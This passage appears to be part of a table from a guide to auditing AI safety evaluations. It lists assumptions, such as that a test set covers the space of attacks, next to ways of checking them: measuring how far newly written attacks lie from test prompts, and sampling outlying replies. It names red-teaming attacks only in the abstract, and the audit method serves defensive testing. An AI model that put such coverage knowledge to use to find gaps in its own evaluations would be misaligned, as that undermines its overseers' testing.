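| A test set covers the space | Share of newly written attacks that lie far from every test prompt | The writers must not have seen the test set, and the auditor should fix what counts as "far" in advance |
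| There are no unusual cases | Each reply's distance to its nearest neighbours, followed by reading the most distant replies and a random sample of the rest | Finding no failures among 5,000 randomly chosen replies is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.06% |
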